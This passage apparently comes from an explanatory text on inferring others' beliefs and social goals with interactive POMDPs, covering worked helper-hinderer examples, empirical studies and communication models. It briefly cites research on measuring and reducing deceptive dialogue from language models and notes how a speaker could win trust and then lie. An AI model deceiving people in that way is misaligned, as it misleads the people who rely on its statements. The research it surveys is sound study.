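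Equilibrium often requires too much consistency to be a good assumption when inferring what people think. With Harsanyi's types, Sarah can be mistaken in equilibrium about what David wants, but she must still be right about how he would behave under each goal he might have. Two people who have played the same game many times may come close to this, but an onlooker who sees a single encounter in a living room has less reason to expect it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether agents that plan the way theirs do would ever settle into an equilibrium, and if so, which kind.

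## How does an observer work back from behaviour to beliefs and goals?

An interactive POMDP gives the probability of each action an agent could take, given its beliefs and goals. An observer who sees the agent act can apply Bayes' rule to these probabilities to infer its beliefs and goals, as in the single-agent case. When the observed agents also model one another, this inference is called inverse multi-agent planning.

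Suppose an observer wants to know whether Bob is helping Alice or hindering her. The method has three steps:

1. The observer lists the hypotheses. Each one specifies what Bob believes about the world ($b$), what his social goal is ($g$) and what he believes Alice's goal to be ($q$).
2. For each hypothesis, the observer solves Bob's planning problem, which gives a policy. Bob may have to predict what Alice will do, so this step often requires a policy for her as well.
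3. The observer multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probabilities that its policy gives to Bob's actions, and rescales the results.

As a formula, for actions $a_1$ to $a_T$:

$$P(b_1,g,q_1 \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto P(b_1,g,q_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid b_t,g,q_t)$$

Bob's beliefs have a time index because he keeps learning. A hypothesis specifies what he believed at the start. The observer works out how what Bob saw would have changed those beliefs, then computes the probability of his next action. The formula assumes that the observer knows what Bob saw. If not, the observer must average over what Bob might have seen. To get the probability of a social goal alone, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

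### Bob locks away the apple

Alice is standing in the corridor from the earlier example, with an apple two steps to her left and a book two steps to her right. Bob sees her take one step left. If he reasons as the observer did in that example, he believes with probability 0.881 that she wants the apple. He then has to lock away one of the items, and he picks the apple.

A hinderer wants to lock away whatever Alice wants. For him, the value of locking away an item is the probability that she wants it, which is 0.881 for the apple and 0.119 for the book. For a helper, the values are the same numbers with a minus sign. Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 2$, a hinderer locks away the apple with probability

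$$\frac{e^{2\times 0.881}}{e^{2\times 0.881}+e^{2\times 0.119}} \approx 0.82,$$

and a helper does so with probability 0.18. If the observer began with equal priors, the probability that Bob is hindering Alice is now 0.82.

This conclusion depends on what Bob believed:

| What Bob saw | His probability that Alice wants the apple | Chance that a hinderer locks away the apple | Chance that a helper does | Observer's probability of hindering |
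|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's step to the left | 0.881 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Something misleading that pointed to the book | 0.119 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If Alice wants the apple, she loses it in both the first and last rows, but in the last row the observer should be 82 per cent confident that Bob meant to help.

The observer may not know whether Bob was watching when Alice moved. Combined with whether he is helping or hindering, this gives four hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.25 if he is equally likely to have been watching or not. After Bob locks away the apple, the probability that he was watching and is hindering rises to 0.41, and the probability that he was watching and is helping falls to 0.09. The two hypotheses in which he saw nothing stay at 0.25 each. The total probability that he is hindering is now 0.66 (0.41 + 0.25).

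The observer still gives a probability of one half (0.41 + 0.09) to Bob having been watching, but that probability is now linked to his goal. Learning later that Bob wants to hinder Alice would raise it to 0.62, and learning that he wants to help her would lower it to 0.26.

A second choice would help with both questions. If Bob learns nothing new, faces the same choice and picks the apple again, the probability of hindering rises to 0.77 and the probability that he was watching rises to 0.59. If he had seen nothing, he would be choosing at random, so picking the same item twice suggests that he has a reason.

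The inference also depends on the options Bob turned down. Suppose he could also have locked away nothing, which has a value of 0 to both a helper and a hinderer. After his first choice of the apple, the probability that he is hindering would then be 0.89 if he saw Alice's step and 0.67 if he saw nothing. A helper who doesn't know what Alice wants has good reason to leave both items alone, so locking away either one is now evidence of hindering.

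If Bob says something, the observer can treat that as another action, with its own probability under each hypothesis.

### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman and colleagues tested a model of this kind against the judgements of 20 adults, who watched short animations of two agents in a maze with a flower and a tree. One agent, Small, wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, but about 40 per cent of its moves failed. The other, Large, could push Small, and its moves never failed. In half the scenarios, the maze also contained a boulder that only Large could move. Large could have the goal of reaching the flower or the tree, or of helping or hindering Small.

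In the model, Large's reward for a social goal is Small's expected reward multiplied by a number $\rho$, minus the cost of Large's own action:

$$R_{\text{Large}}(s,a) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{Small}}(s)] - c(s,a)$$

A helper has a positive $\rho$ and a hinderer has a negative one, and the size of $\rho$ determines how much Large cares about Small compared with its own effort. The definition doesn't specify any particular behaviour, so Large might help by pushing Small towards the flower, moving the boulder or getting out of the way, depending on the maze.

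Small is at level 0 because it expects Large to move at random, influenced only by the penalty for each move. Large is at level 1 because it plans using a model of how Small plans, and the observer is at level 2. Unlike in the example with Bob, both agents can see the whole maze and Large knows what Small wants, so the observer's hypotheses include the agents' goals but not their beliefs. An observer who used this model to judge Bob would tend to mistake a misinformed helper for a hinderer.

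The version of the model in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 30 hypotheses, which all start with the same probability. Each hypothesis combines one of two possible goals for the smaller agent, one of three for the larger agent (either of two places, or neither) and one of five strengths of social goal, from strong hindering through indifference to strong helping.

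Ullman and colleagues stopped each of their 24 scenarios at three points before the end, often while Large's behaviour still fitted several goals. At each stop and again after the full video, the adults judged what Large wanted, making 96 judgements each. The rival model weighted ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved and how close it was to Small. Ullman and colleagues fitted these weights to the adults' judgements. The table gives each model's correlation with the average judgements.

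| What Large wants | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| The flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| The tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| To help Small | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| To hinder Small | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four together | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model was slightly better than inverse planning at predicting judgements about the flower and the tree. It matched inverse planning at separating social goals from the other two (0.84 for both), probably because an agent that moves away from the flower and the tree is likely to have a social goal. But it was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. In one scenario, Large stepped off one of the goal objects and into Small's path. That single step was strong evidence of hindering for both people and the inverse-planning model, but the cue model's output was still ambiguous eight frames later.

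The cue model also transferred badly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenarios in which no boulder moved and tested it on the others, the correlation fell to 0.42, and it was 0.36 when they swapped the two sets. They had picked the range of reward parameters in their own model to fit the data well, so its correlations are probably somewhat too high as well. But after the full videos, their model and the adults favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

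People's judgements differed from the model's more often early on. In one scenario, Small was already close to the flower when Large came up from below, pushed Small one step closer and went off to the tree. People saw this as helping, but it did not count as helping under the model, because Small was about to get there anyway and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach, which the model's definition of helping does not capture.

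An observer can also fail to recognise a real helper or hinderer. Chandra and colleagues animated a helpful robot and a cube of cheese, each following its best policy. The cheese was already where it wanted to be and needed no help, so the robot looked indifferent. In another animation, a hindering robot blocked the cheese by moving onto a tile, but looked as if it might just want the tile. Chandra and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the movements from which an inverse planner would most strongly infer a given social goal. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely to recognise the two characters' relationship in these animations than in ones made with ordinary planning.

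### When the observer takes part

An observer outside the scene learns from what Bob does but has no influence on him. If Alice wants to know whether Bob is helping her, she has to consider how she influenced him. Her own step to the left gave Bob his belief about her goal, so she has to work out how likely his action was given what she did and what he saw of it. The belief update of an interactive POMDP accounts for this by including the agent's own action.

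Alice can also act to learn more. If she had stood still, Bob would not have known what she wanted, and she would have learned nothing about his social goal from his choice of item. If she had taken two steps to the left before he chose, he would have been 98 per cent sure that she wanted the apple. If he had then locked it away, the probability that his goal was to hinder her would have been 0.87 instead of 0.82. She might do even better to walk towards the book, which she doesn't mind losing, and see whether Bob locks that away. But this only works if Bob believes her movements show what she wants.

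*Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) applies the same idea to computer security, where a defender deceives an attacker to learn the attacker's goals.

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that a participant cannot separate inference from planning, because each requires the other. Doing both can take a lot of computation, which the paper reduces with neural networks.

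In the example, Alice knows how Bob's values depend on his social goal and has only a few hypotheses to compare. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, assume that the learner knows much less. They use the two-player tiger game, with a level-1 player learning about a level-0 player. The learner knows which actions the other player can take, what it can observe, and that it plans for an unlimited future, discounting later rewards. The learner does not know the eight numbers that describe the other player's initial belief, its rewards, how it thinks the tiger moves and how well it thinks it hears.

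There are infinitely many combinations of eight such numbers, so the learner starts with 2,000 random guesses. For each guess, it solves the other player's planning problem, predicts an action and updates the other player's belief. It weights the guess by how well the prediction fits the growls and creaks it has heard. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to these weights and changes each one slightly, so they don't all end up at a few values.

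In the main experiment, the other player waits for three growls in a row from the same side before it opens the opposite door. The learner initially considers all probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely, and all rewards from −200 to 200. After 50 turns, its average guesses were close to the truth:

| What the learner had to infer about the other player | True value | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
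| Initial probability that the tiger is on the left | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Probability that the tiger stays put while the player listens | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Probability that the tiger is on the left after the player opens a door | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Probability of hearing the growl from the correct side | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Probability of a growl from the left after opening the left door | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −0.95 |
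| Reward for meeting the tiger | −100 | −99.23 |
| Reward for finding the prize | 10 | 10.09 |

The value of 0.67 comes from the level-0 player's crude assumption that the learner picks one of the three actions at random, and so opens a door two times out of three. The tiger stays where it is whenever the learner opens no door, and half of the time when it opens one, so the probability that the tiger doesn't move is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.67. The learner has therefore inferred the other player's belief about how the world works from that player's behaviour, and the belief may well be false.

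The learner also got the rewards right, which is surprising because multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number does not change which action is best. A player with rewards of −0.5, −50 and 5 would behave exactly the same, and the learner could not have distinguished the two players from what it heard. The close match must be partly due to the priors or the sampling procedure.

Han and Gmytrasiewicz point out that simpler policies fit more models. Their second player hears very well and has little to fear from the tiger, so it alternates between listening and opening a door. The third gets as much reward for listening as for finding the prize, so it always listens. The learner can't infer much about the beliefs and rewards of a player who always listens, but it can easily predict that player's next action. Over ten runs with each player, the learner made fewer wrong predictions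 on average than fictitious play or the no-information model.

Later in 2018, Han and Gmytrasiewicz presented a further version of *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In this version, the learner also infers the other agent's level. According to the published reviews, intentional models of levels 0 to 3 all did better than fictitious play on the tiger game and on a problem with unmanned aircraft. The reviewers had doubts about the comparison, which left out standard methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning. One noted that even these small problems took 1,000 to 2,000 samples and long run times, and asked why anyone would not use a subintentional model for larger problems.

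*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) has a much cheaper way to learn about levels. It assumes that levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution, and it represents uncertainty about the average level with a gamma distribution that has parameters $a$ and $b$. If an opponent plays strategies of levels $k_1$ to $k_m$ over $m$ rounds, the expected average level changes from $a/b$ to

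$$\frac{a+\sum_r k_r}{b+m}.$$

For example, with $a = b = 2$, the expected average starts at 1. After three rounds with strategies of levels 0, 2 and 2, it is 1.2. This update takes almost no computation, but the observer must tell which level of strategy the opponent played in each round, which can be difficult when strategies of different levels lead to the same action.

### Inferring what a person thinks of a robot

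Sometimes an agent needs to know what another agent believes about it. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) gives the example of people walking past a robotic arm that is packing a box. Someone who is confident the arm will stay near the box may pass close by to save time, while someone who thinks it might swing out will keep more distance. Both want to get past, so the difference in their paths reveals something about what they expect the robot to do.

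A robot could estimate how a person sees it by simulating what they have observed of it and how that would have changed their view. Brooks and Szafir call this an open-loop model because it ignores the person's actions. The robot must also know what the person believed at the start. Brooks and Szafir's method instead infers the person's view from their actions, using an interactive POMDP in which the person has a simple model of the robot, a rule for how it will move in each situation. In I-POMDP terms, the person is at level 1 and the robot is at level 2.

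To test the method, Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people online to steer a character through a grid towards one of three goals while avoiding a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the character's starting point, or chased the character. Players learned in advance which it would do and had to answer a question about it correctly before they could begin, so Brooks and Szafir knew what each player believed about the robot. They used the data from ten players to set the rewards in their model, and tested it on the other 92.

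The method identified the right belief in 45.2 per cent of trials, against 25 per cent for guessing. In 78.5 per cent, the right belief was among the two most likely, against 50 per cent for guessing. In most of its errors, the method confused the two robots that are safe to walk past (the one that stood still and the one with a fixed destination) or the two that are unsafe (the random robot and the chaser). The players' paths therefore mainly revealed whether they thought the robot was safe.

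Brooks and Szafir also expected that accounting for the player's view of the robot would make it easier to infer which goal the player was heading for. They found no clear benefit over assuming that the player saw the robot as a stationary obstacle. The method assumes that people do not change their view of the robot during an encounter.

The players in that study had correct beliefs about the robot, whereas *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studies people whose beliefs about a machine may be wrong. A person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner replies with a statement about the rule. The teacher ends the session once they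 think the learner knows the rule.

Teachers may concentrate on cards that resemble the rule and forget to rule out the alternatives. If every red card so far has also been a diamond, the learner can't tell whether the rule is about colour or shape, but a teacher who is thinking about colour may not notice. To detect this bias, the learner keeps several models of the teacher with different degrees of bias, and gives more probability to those that correctly predict which cards the teacher places. The learner is at level 2 because each model of the teacher contains a simpler model of the learner, which represents what the teacher thinks the learner knows.

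When the learner finds a large enough gap between what it knows and what the teacher seems to think it knows, it points this out. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to learn that the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. Callaghan and colleagues use the interactive POMDP only to track beliefs and do not solve it to find the best reply, which would take the most computation.

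With simulated teachers, the learner finally assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct model when the teacher was biased and 0.9 when the teacher was unbiased. Callaghan and colleagues then recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, each of whom taught three learners. One was the level-2 learner, and the other two were level-0 learners, which could only say how sure they were about parts of the rule. To make the comparison fairer, the level-0 learners also sometimes gave two statements at once. One level-0 learner did so whenever the level-2 model would have pointed out a gap, and the other did so at random times.

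After feedback with two statements, people chose more informative cards when teaching the level-2 learner than when teaching either of the other two (p < 0.003 for both comparisons). After a single statement, which was the same kind for all three learners, they chose better cards with the two learners that used the level-2 model's timing than with the one that used random timing. Both the timing and the content of the feedback therefore seem to have helped. But Callaghan and colleagues did not compare the learner's estimates with what the teachers believed, so these results are only indirect evidence that the estimates were accurate.

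There was less evidence that people taught the level-2 learner faster. They needed fewer cards with it than with the level-0 learner that had the same timing (p < 0.044), but the overall difference between the three learners was not significant at the 5 per cent level. They took about as long to choose each card and finish the session as they did with the other learners. They rated its feedback as more useful, at an average of 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others, but were no more confident that it had understood them. Many said they could not tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach.

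## What does speech add to the evidence of actions?

People can talk about anything, including what they know about each other's minds, which their actions may never show. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday: 15, 16 and 19 May, 17 and 18 June, 14 and 16 July, and 14, 15 and 17 August. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, but he knows Bernard doesn't either. Bernard would know if the day were the 18th or the 19th, which each appear only once in the list, so Albert's remark about Bernard's mind rules out May and June, which contain five of the ten dates. Bernard says he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th. Albert then says he knows it too, which leaves 16 July.

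The puzzle only works if Albert and Bernard are telling the truth. An observer who can't assume this can treat an utterance as an action that the speaker chooses for its effect on a listener's beliefs. The speaker then has a policy for utterances, $\pi(u \mid b,g,q)$, the probability that a speaker with belief $b$, social goal $g$ and belief $q$ about the listener's goal says $u$. The observer can invert this policy with Bayes' rule, as with any other action.

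### Bob says where the apple is

Suppose Alice wants the apple, which is in either the cabinet or the fridge. Bob knows that she wants it and expects her to look wherever he tells her. If he is helping, it is worth 1 to him if she looks where he thinks the apple is, and 0 if she looks in the other place. If he is hindering, these values are −1 and 0. Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 2.2$, a helper who believes that the apple is in the cabinet says so with probability

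$$\frac{e^{2.2}}{e^{2.2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.9.$$

A hinderer who believes it is in the fridge also says "cabinet" with probability 0.9. For the other two combinations, the probability is 0.1.

Bob says that the apple is in the cabinet. The third column of numbers is for an observer who also saw Bob put the apple in the fridge earlier. This observer therefore assigns a probability of 0.95 to Bob believing that the apple is in the fridge.

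| Bob's goal and belief | Probability of saying "cabinet" | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior if Bob was seen using the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping, believes cabinet | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Helping, believes fridge | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Hindering, believes cabinet | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Hindering, believes fridge | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.855 |

With equal priors, Bob's statement leaves both the probability that he is hindering and the probability that he believes the apple is in the cabinet at 0.5. It only makes his goal and his belief correlated. Once the observer has separate evidence of what Bob believes, the statement raises the probability that he is hindering to 0.86.

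Finding out that the statement was false is weaker evidence. Suppose the observer did not see Bob with the apple, thinks Bob has an 80 per cent chance of being right about where it is, and then finds it in the fridge. The probability that Bob was hindering is then only 0.74, because a helper might have been mistaken.

Unlike the observer, Alice wants to know where the apple is. For her, Bob's statement is a report about the kitchen as well as evidence about his mind, and it may change where she looks whether or not it is true. If she starts with no idea where the apple is, is sure that Bob knows, and assigns probability $h$ to his helping her, her probability for the cabinet after he speaks is $0.1 + 0.8h$. At $h = 0.9$ this is 0.82. At $h = 0.5$ it is 0.5, so she has learned nothing about where the apple is. At $h = 0.1$ it is 0.18, so she should look in the fridge.

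She can also give the report less weight because Bob may be badly informed. If $h = 0.9$ but he has only an 80 per cent chance of being right, she assigns the cabinet a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.82.

A simpler listener ignores the speaker's motives and gives any stated fact a fixed probability $1-\varepsilon$ of being true. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes such a listener when it estimates how a speaker's statements affect somebody else. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this listener would be 90 per cent sure that Bob's statement about the cabinet was true, whatever Bob wanted.

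If Bob expects Alice to be suspicious, his policy changes too. A hinderer who thinks she will do the opposite of what he says has a reason to tell the truth. If he thinks she will ignore him, both statements have the same value and he picks one at random. Game theorists call this communication cheap talk, because the payoffs don't depend on the message itself. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) explains that lying in these games doesn't in itself lower the speaker's payoff or create any risk. Speakers may still tell the truth in equilibrium, but not because anyone detects or punishes lies.

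Oey, Schachner and Vul, in *Designing good deception*, argue that people who lie weigh what they stand to gain against how plausible the lie is, on the assumption that the listener is rational. Actions can mislead in the same way. Schulz, Alon and colleagues, in *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, use an interactive POMDP to study a buyer whose actions serve as signals to a seller. The outcome depends on how many levels deep each reasons about the other.

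### Adding messages to the belief update

Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, add messages to the interactive POMDP to make a communicative interactive POMDP. On each turn, an agent can take one physical action and send one message. A message is a probability distribution over anything the agent could have beliefs about, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6", and it does not have to match what the agent believes. Rewards can depend on the message, so sending one can lower the agent's reward.

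If $i$ sends message $m_s$ and receives message $m_r$, its new belief is

$$b_i'(s',b_j',\hat\theta_j) = \eta \sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j,\hat\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(m_r,a_j \mid b_j,\hat\theta_j)\; T_i\, O_i \sum_{o_j} O_j\; \tau(b_j,a_j,m_r,o_j,m_s,b_j').$$

The functions $T_i$, $O_i$ and $O_j$ are the same as before. The message $i$ sends appears only in $\tau$, the simulated update of $j$'s belief, because messages do not change the tiger's location. The message $i$ receives appears next to $j$'s action, in the probability that a $j$ with this belief and frame would send that message and take that action. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari treat this term as a measure of $j$'s sincerity and compute it with the softmax choice rule over all pairs of messages and actions, so $j$ is sincere to the extent that sincerity increases its expected utility. Silence also counts as a message and can be informative.

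Gmytrasiewicz gives the example of a friend, Joe, who tells you in your hotel in Palo Alto that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside. Joe may be a prankster, which would be part of his frame. Or he may be sincere but wrong because his weather app is set to Chicago. If you see him putting on shorts and a T-shirt, you have reason to doubt that he believes what he said. The update evaluates each hypothesis about Joe against both what he said and what he put on.

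Gmytrasiewicz's version of the tiger game shows why a listener should not take even an honest message literally. Growls come from the tiger's side only 60 per cent of the time. The players share an interest, since each gets 20 if they open the prize door together but loses 100 if they open different doors. After one growl from the left, a player believes with probability 0.6 that the tiger is on the left, and after a second, 0.69. Its partner then reports a probability of 0.6. A listener who averaged this with its own belief would become less sure, even though the report supports that belief. A Bayesian listener works out that the partner must have heard a growl from the left, counts it as a third growl, and moves to 0.77.

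On the next turn the partner reports 0.77, which is based on three growls. The first player already knows about two of them, because it heard one itself and told the partner about it, and the partner reported the other earlier. Adding the third growl and the latest one it heard itself, the first player has counted five growls, which gives 0.88. Treating the whole report as new evidence would have given 0.94.

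If every growl comes from the left, the two players reach 0.94 on the fifth time step, while a player alone would reach it on the eighth. Messages also help the player predict that its partner won't open the other door. But this worked example assumes that both players are known to be friendly. If the partner might gain from misleading the player, the player must also consider hypotheses in which the partner heard a growl from the right and is lying. Messages that conflict with what the player itself hears then raise the probability that the partner is unfriendly. Gmytrasiewicz sets out this case but leaves the calculation for later work.

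A communicative interactive POMDP is more general than an ordinary one and at least as hard to solve, since the agent has to choose among all combinations of messages and actions.

### Who takes words literally?

A level-0 agent has no model of a speaker, so it cannot reason about why someone said something. Gmytrasiewicz lets it take messages literally by averaging them into its own belief with a fixed weight.

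The Rational Speech Act model, which linguists and psychologists use to explain how people understand more than a sentence literally means, also starts from a literal listener. Say that a shelf holds a green apple, a red apple and a red mug, and Alice asks for one of them with a single word that describes it. She says "apple". A literal listener considers both apples equally likely. A speaker at level 1 chooses each word in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to pick the right object. If she wants the green apple, "green" would always work and "apple" would work half the time, so she says "apple" with probability 1/3. If she wants the red apple, "red" and "apple" each work half the time, so she says "apple" with probability 1/2. A listener at level 2 inverts this policy and gives the red apple a probability of

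$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3} = 0.6.$$

The listener learns from the word Alice did not use, just as an observer learns from an action Bob turned down. In this example, Alice wants to be understood. Gmytrasiewicz also models the speaker as maximising expected utility, but that utility can be selfish and include rewards many turns later. Joe might enjoy his prank today but lose out if you never believe him again.

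The choice of a level-0 listener affects every level above it. If a level-0 agent ignores messages, a level-1 agent has no reason to send it any, and a level-2 agent has nothing to interpret. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) solved this problem by assuming a gullible listener with a fixed idea of which messages go with which states. Their 2023 paper, *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, instead lets the listener learn from experience. The listener counts how often it has received each message in each state and uses these counts to judge the next message, without considering who sent it or why.

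In their small example, the state is either plus or minus, and the listener's own sensor is right 85 per cent of the time. The listener initially considers it equally likely that messages are always right, right half the time or always wrong. When its sensor and a message both indicate plus, the listener is 85 per cent sure of plus, the same as with the sensor alone, because it has no reason yet to trust the message. But the agreement raises its probability that messages are always right from 33 to 57 per cent. If the state were then reset at random and another message indicated plus, the listener would be 73 per cent sure of plus before using its sensor.

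In tests on the tiger game, this listener became sure of the tiger's position faster than one without messages, and over 30 time steps it nearly learned the true message frequencies. However, the speed test used an agent that always listened and always received the same message. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz also warn that a more sophisticated speaker could exploit the listener by sending accurate messages until the listener trusts them, then sending a false one.

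### Combining instructions with actions

When the speaker is known to be cooperative, the observer can drop the hypotheses about lying and use speech to infer what the speaker wants. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that does this. In one scene, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The assistant should fetch three of each, because the request specifies the kind of object and the plates indicate how many.

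CLIPS assumes that the person makes a plan for both of them, follows their own part and expects the assistant to follow the rest. When the person speaks, they mention a few important steps of this plan. A language model estimates how likely the exact wording would be if those were the steps they had in mind. For a goal $g$ and a joint plan $\pi$, the assistant computes

$$P(g,\pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g,\pi)\prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)\,P(a_t \mid s_t,\pi),$$

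where $u_t$ is what the person says at time $t$, if anything, and $a_t$ is what they do. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost to the person, averaged over the goals and plans that are still possible.

The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat them as interventions, which affect the world but are not evidence about what the person wants. If an assistant that has stood still so far instead treated its inaction as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person has a goal that needs no help.

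CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person needs one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors, and on 25 household scenes. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

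In the gem puzzles, guessing would score 0.25, so the actions revealed very little on their own. They were much more useful when combined with an instruction, because they could show which of several red keys the person meant. In some puzzles, all the evidence together still fit more than one goal, so no method could reach a score of 1.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked 100 people to solve 15 gem puzzles each. On average, people gave the true goal a probability of 0.67. Their judgements about goals had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS, 0.74 with those of a version of CLIPS that used only instructions, and 0.15 with those of a version that used only actions. Assistants that took the instruction literally, and so accepted any key that fitted the description, needed plans about one and a half times as long as CLIPS did.

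These results come from short scenes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions. In the efficiency tests, the person was a simulated agent that followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also checks every possible goal and plan, which would take too long in a more complex setting. It has no hypothesis in which the speaker wants the assistant to fail, so it could not be used to judge Bob.

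### Deciding what is worth saying

CLIPS interprets speech but does not produce it. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses an interactive POMDP for a robot that has to decide when to speak. The robot is at level 1, so it has beliefs about what the person believes and wants. At each step, it can share one fact it is fairly sure of, ask for one it thinks the person may know, or stay silent.

Working out how each possible remark would affect the whole task is difficult, so GOMA uses a substitute. The robot runs a planner to predict what the person will do now and what they would do if they knew the fact. The value of sharing fact $n$ is the difference between the two plans, minus a cost $C$ for speaking:

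$$R(\text{share } n) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{after}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{before}}\big) - C$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same. To value a question, the robot compares its own plans with and without the answer. Silence has a value of 0, and the robot picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the robot knows that the apple is in the fridge, and Alice, who wants it, is equally likely to try the fridge or the cabinet next. If she would certainly go to the fridge once she knew, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With a penalty of 0.1 for speaking, the robot should tell her. If she already had a 95% chance of going to the fridge, the divergence would be only 0.05 and the robot should keep quiet. It should also keep quiet if she doesn't need the apple, even if she has no idea where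 it is.

Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA with simulated partners. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, two cooks work in separate rooms and must finish their dishes at about the same time so that nothing goes cold. The table gives the average total cost, which counts steps, messages and cold food.

| How the assistant communicates | Total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.06 |
| Not at all | 65.05 |
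| Reports every finished step and regularly asks about progress | 72.0 |

In 25 simulated household scenes, the GOMA assistant finished in about 20 steps, a speed-up of 55.8 per cent over a person working alone. An assistant that talked on a fixed schedule did worse than one that didn't talk. Another, which shared random facts about objects, talked a lot but only occasionally said anything useful. CoELA, which used a language model to decide what to say, mostly reported progress on its own part of the task and did not mention objects that its partner was looking for.

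Twelve people then worked with each kind of assistant in the household scenes. GOMA again gave the largest speed-up, and people rated it highest. Although it inferred goals by the same method as CoELA, people thought only GOMA understood what they wanted, probably because it told them things they needed to know. The sample is small, with three trials for each scene.

GOMA's measure rewards any change in the person's plan, so a convincing false statement could score as well as a true one. The robot doesn't lie because it can only share what it believes. The robot assumes the person will believe whatever it tells them. In the human experiment, people stopped paying attention to the assistant that shared random facts, and a listener model like GOMA's could not have predicted that.

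## Where does the recursion stop, and what does stopping cost?

GOMA's robot reasons about what a person believes and wants, but the person in its model never reasons about the robot. Every interactive POMDP has to stop the recursion somewhere, because unlimited nesting is not computable in general. As a result, an agent cannot recognise another agent that reasons at its own depth or deeper.

### Why the nesting cannot go on for ever

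In the belief update of an interactive POMDP, each simulation of the other agent contains another simulation one level down. If the number of levels is unlimited, a program that follows them all never finishes the first step. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore call infinitely nested beliefs only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can get closer to the answer by going deeper but can never reach it. Even with a fixed level, planning over an unlimited future is undecidable, as it is for an ordinary POMDP.

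There is also a logical problem, which a faster computer would not solve. Suppose Bob hides an apple in the cabinet or the fridge, and Alice may look in one of them. She gets 1 if she finds it, and he gets 1 if she doesn't. Each has a program that predicts exactly what the other will do and then picks the best reply. If Alice is going to look in the cabinet, Bob's program predicts this and he uses the fridge. But then Alice's program predicts the fridge, so she looks there instead, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that she looks in the fridge also leads to a contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes the same difficulty for programs in general. Two programs that simulate each other loop forever, and no procedure can predict every program, because one could write a program that uses the procedure to predict itself and then does the opposite.

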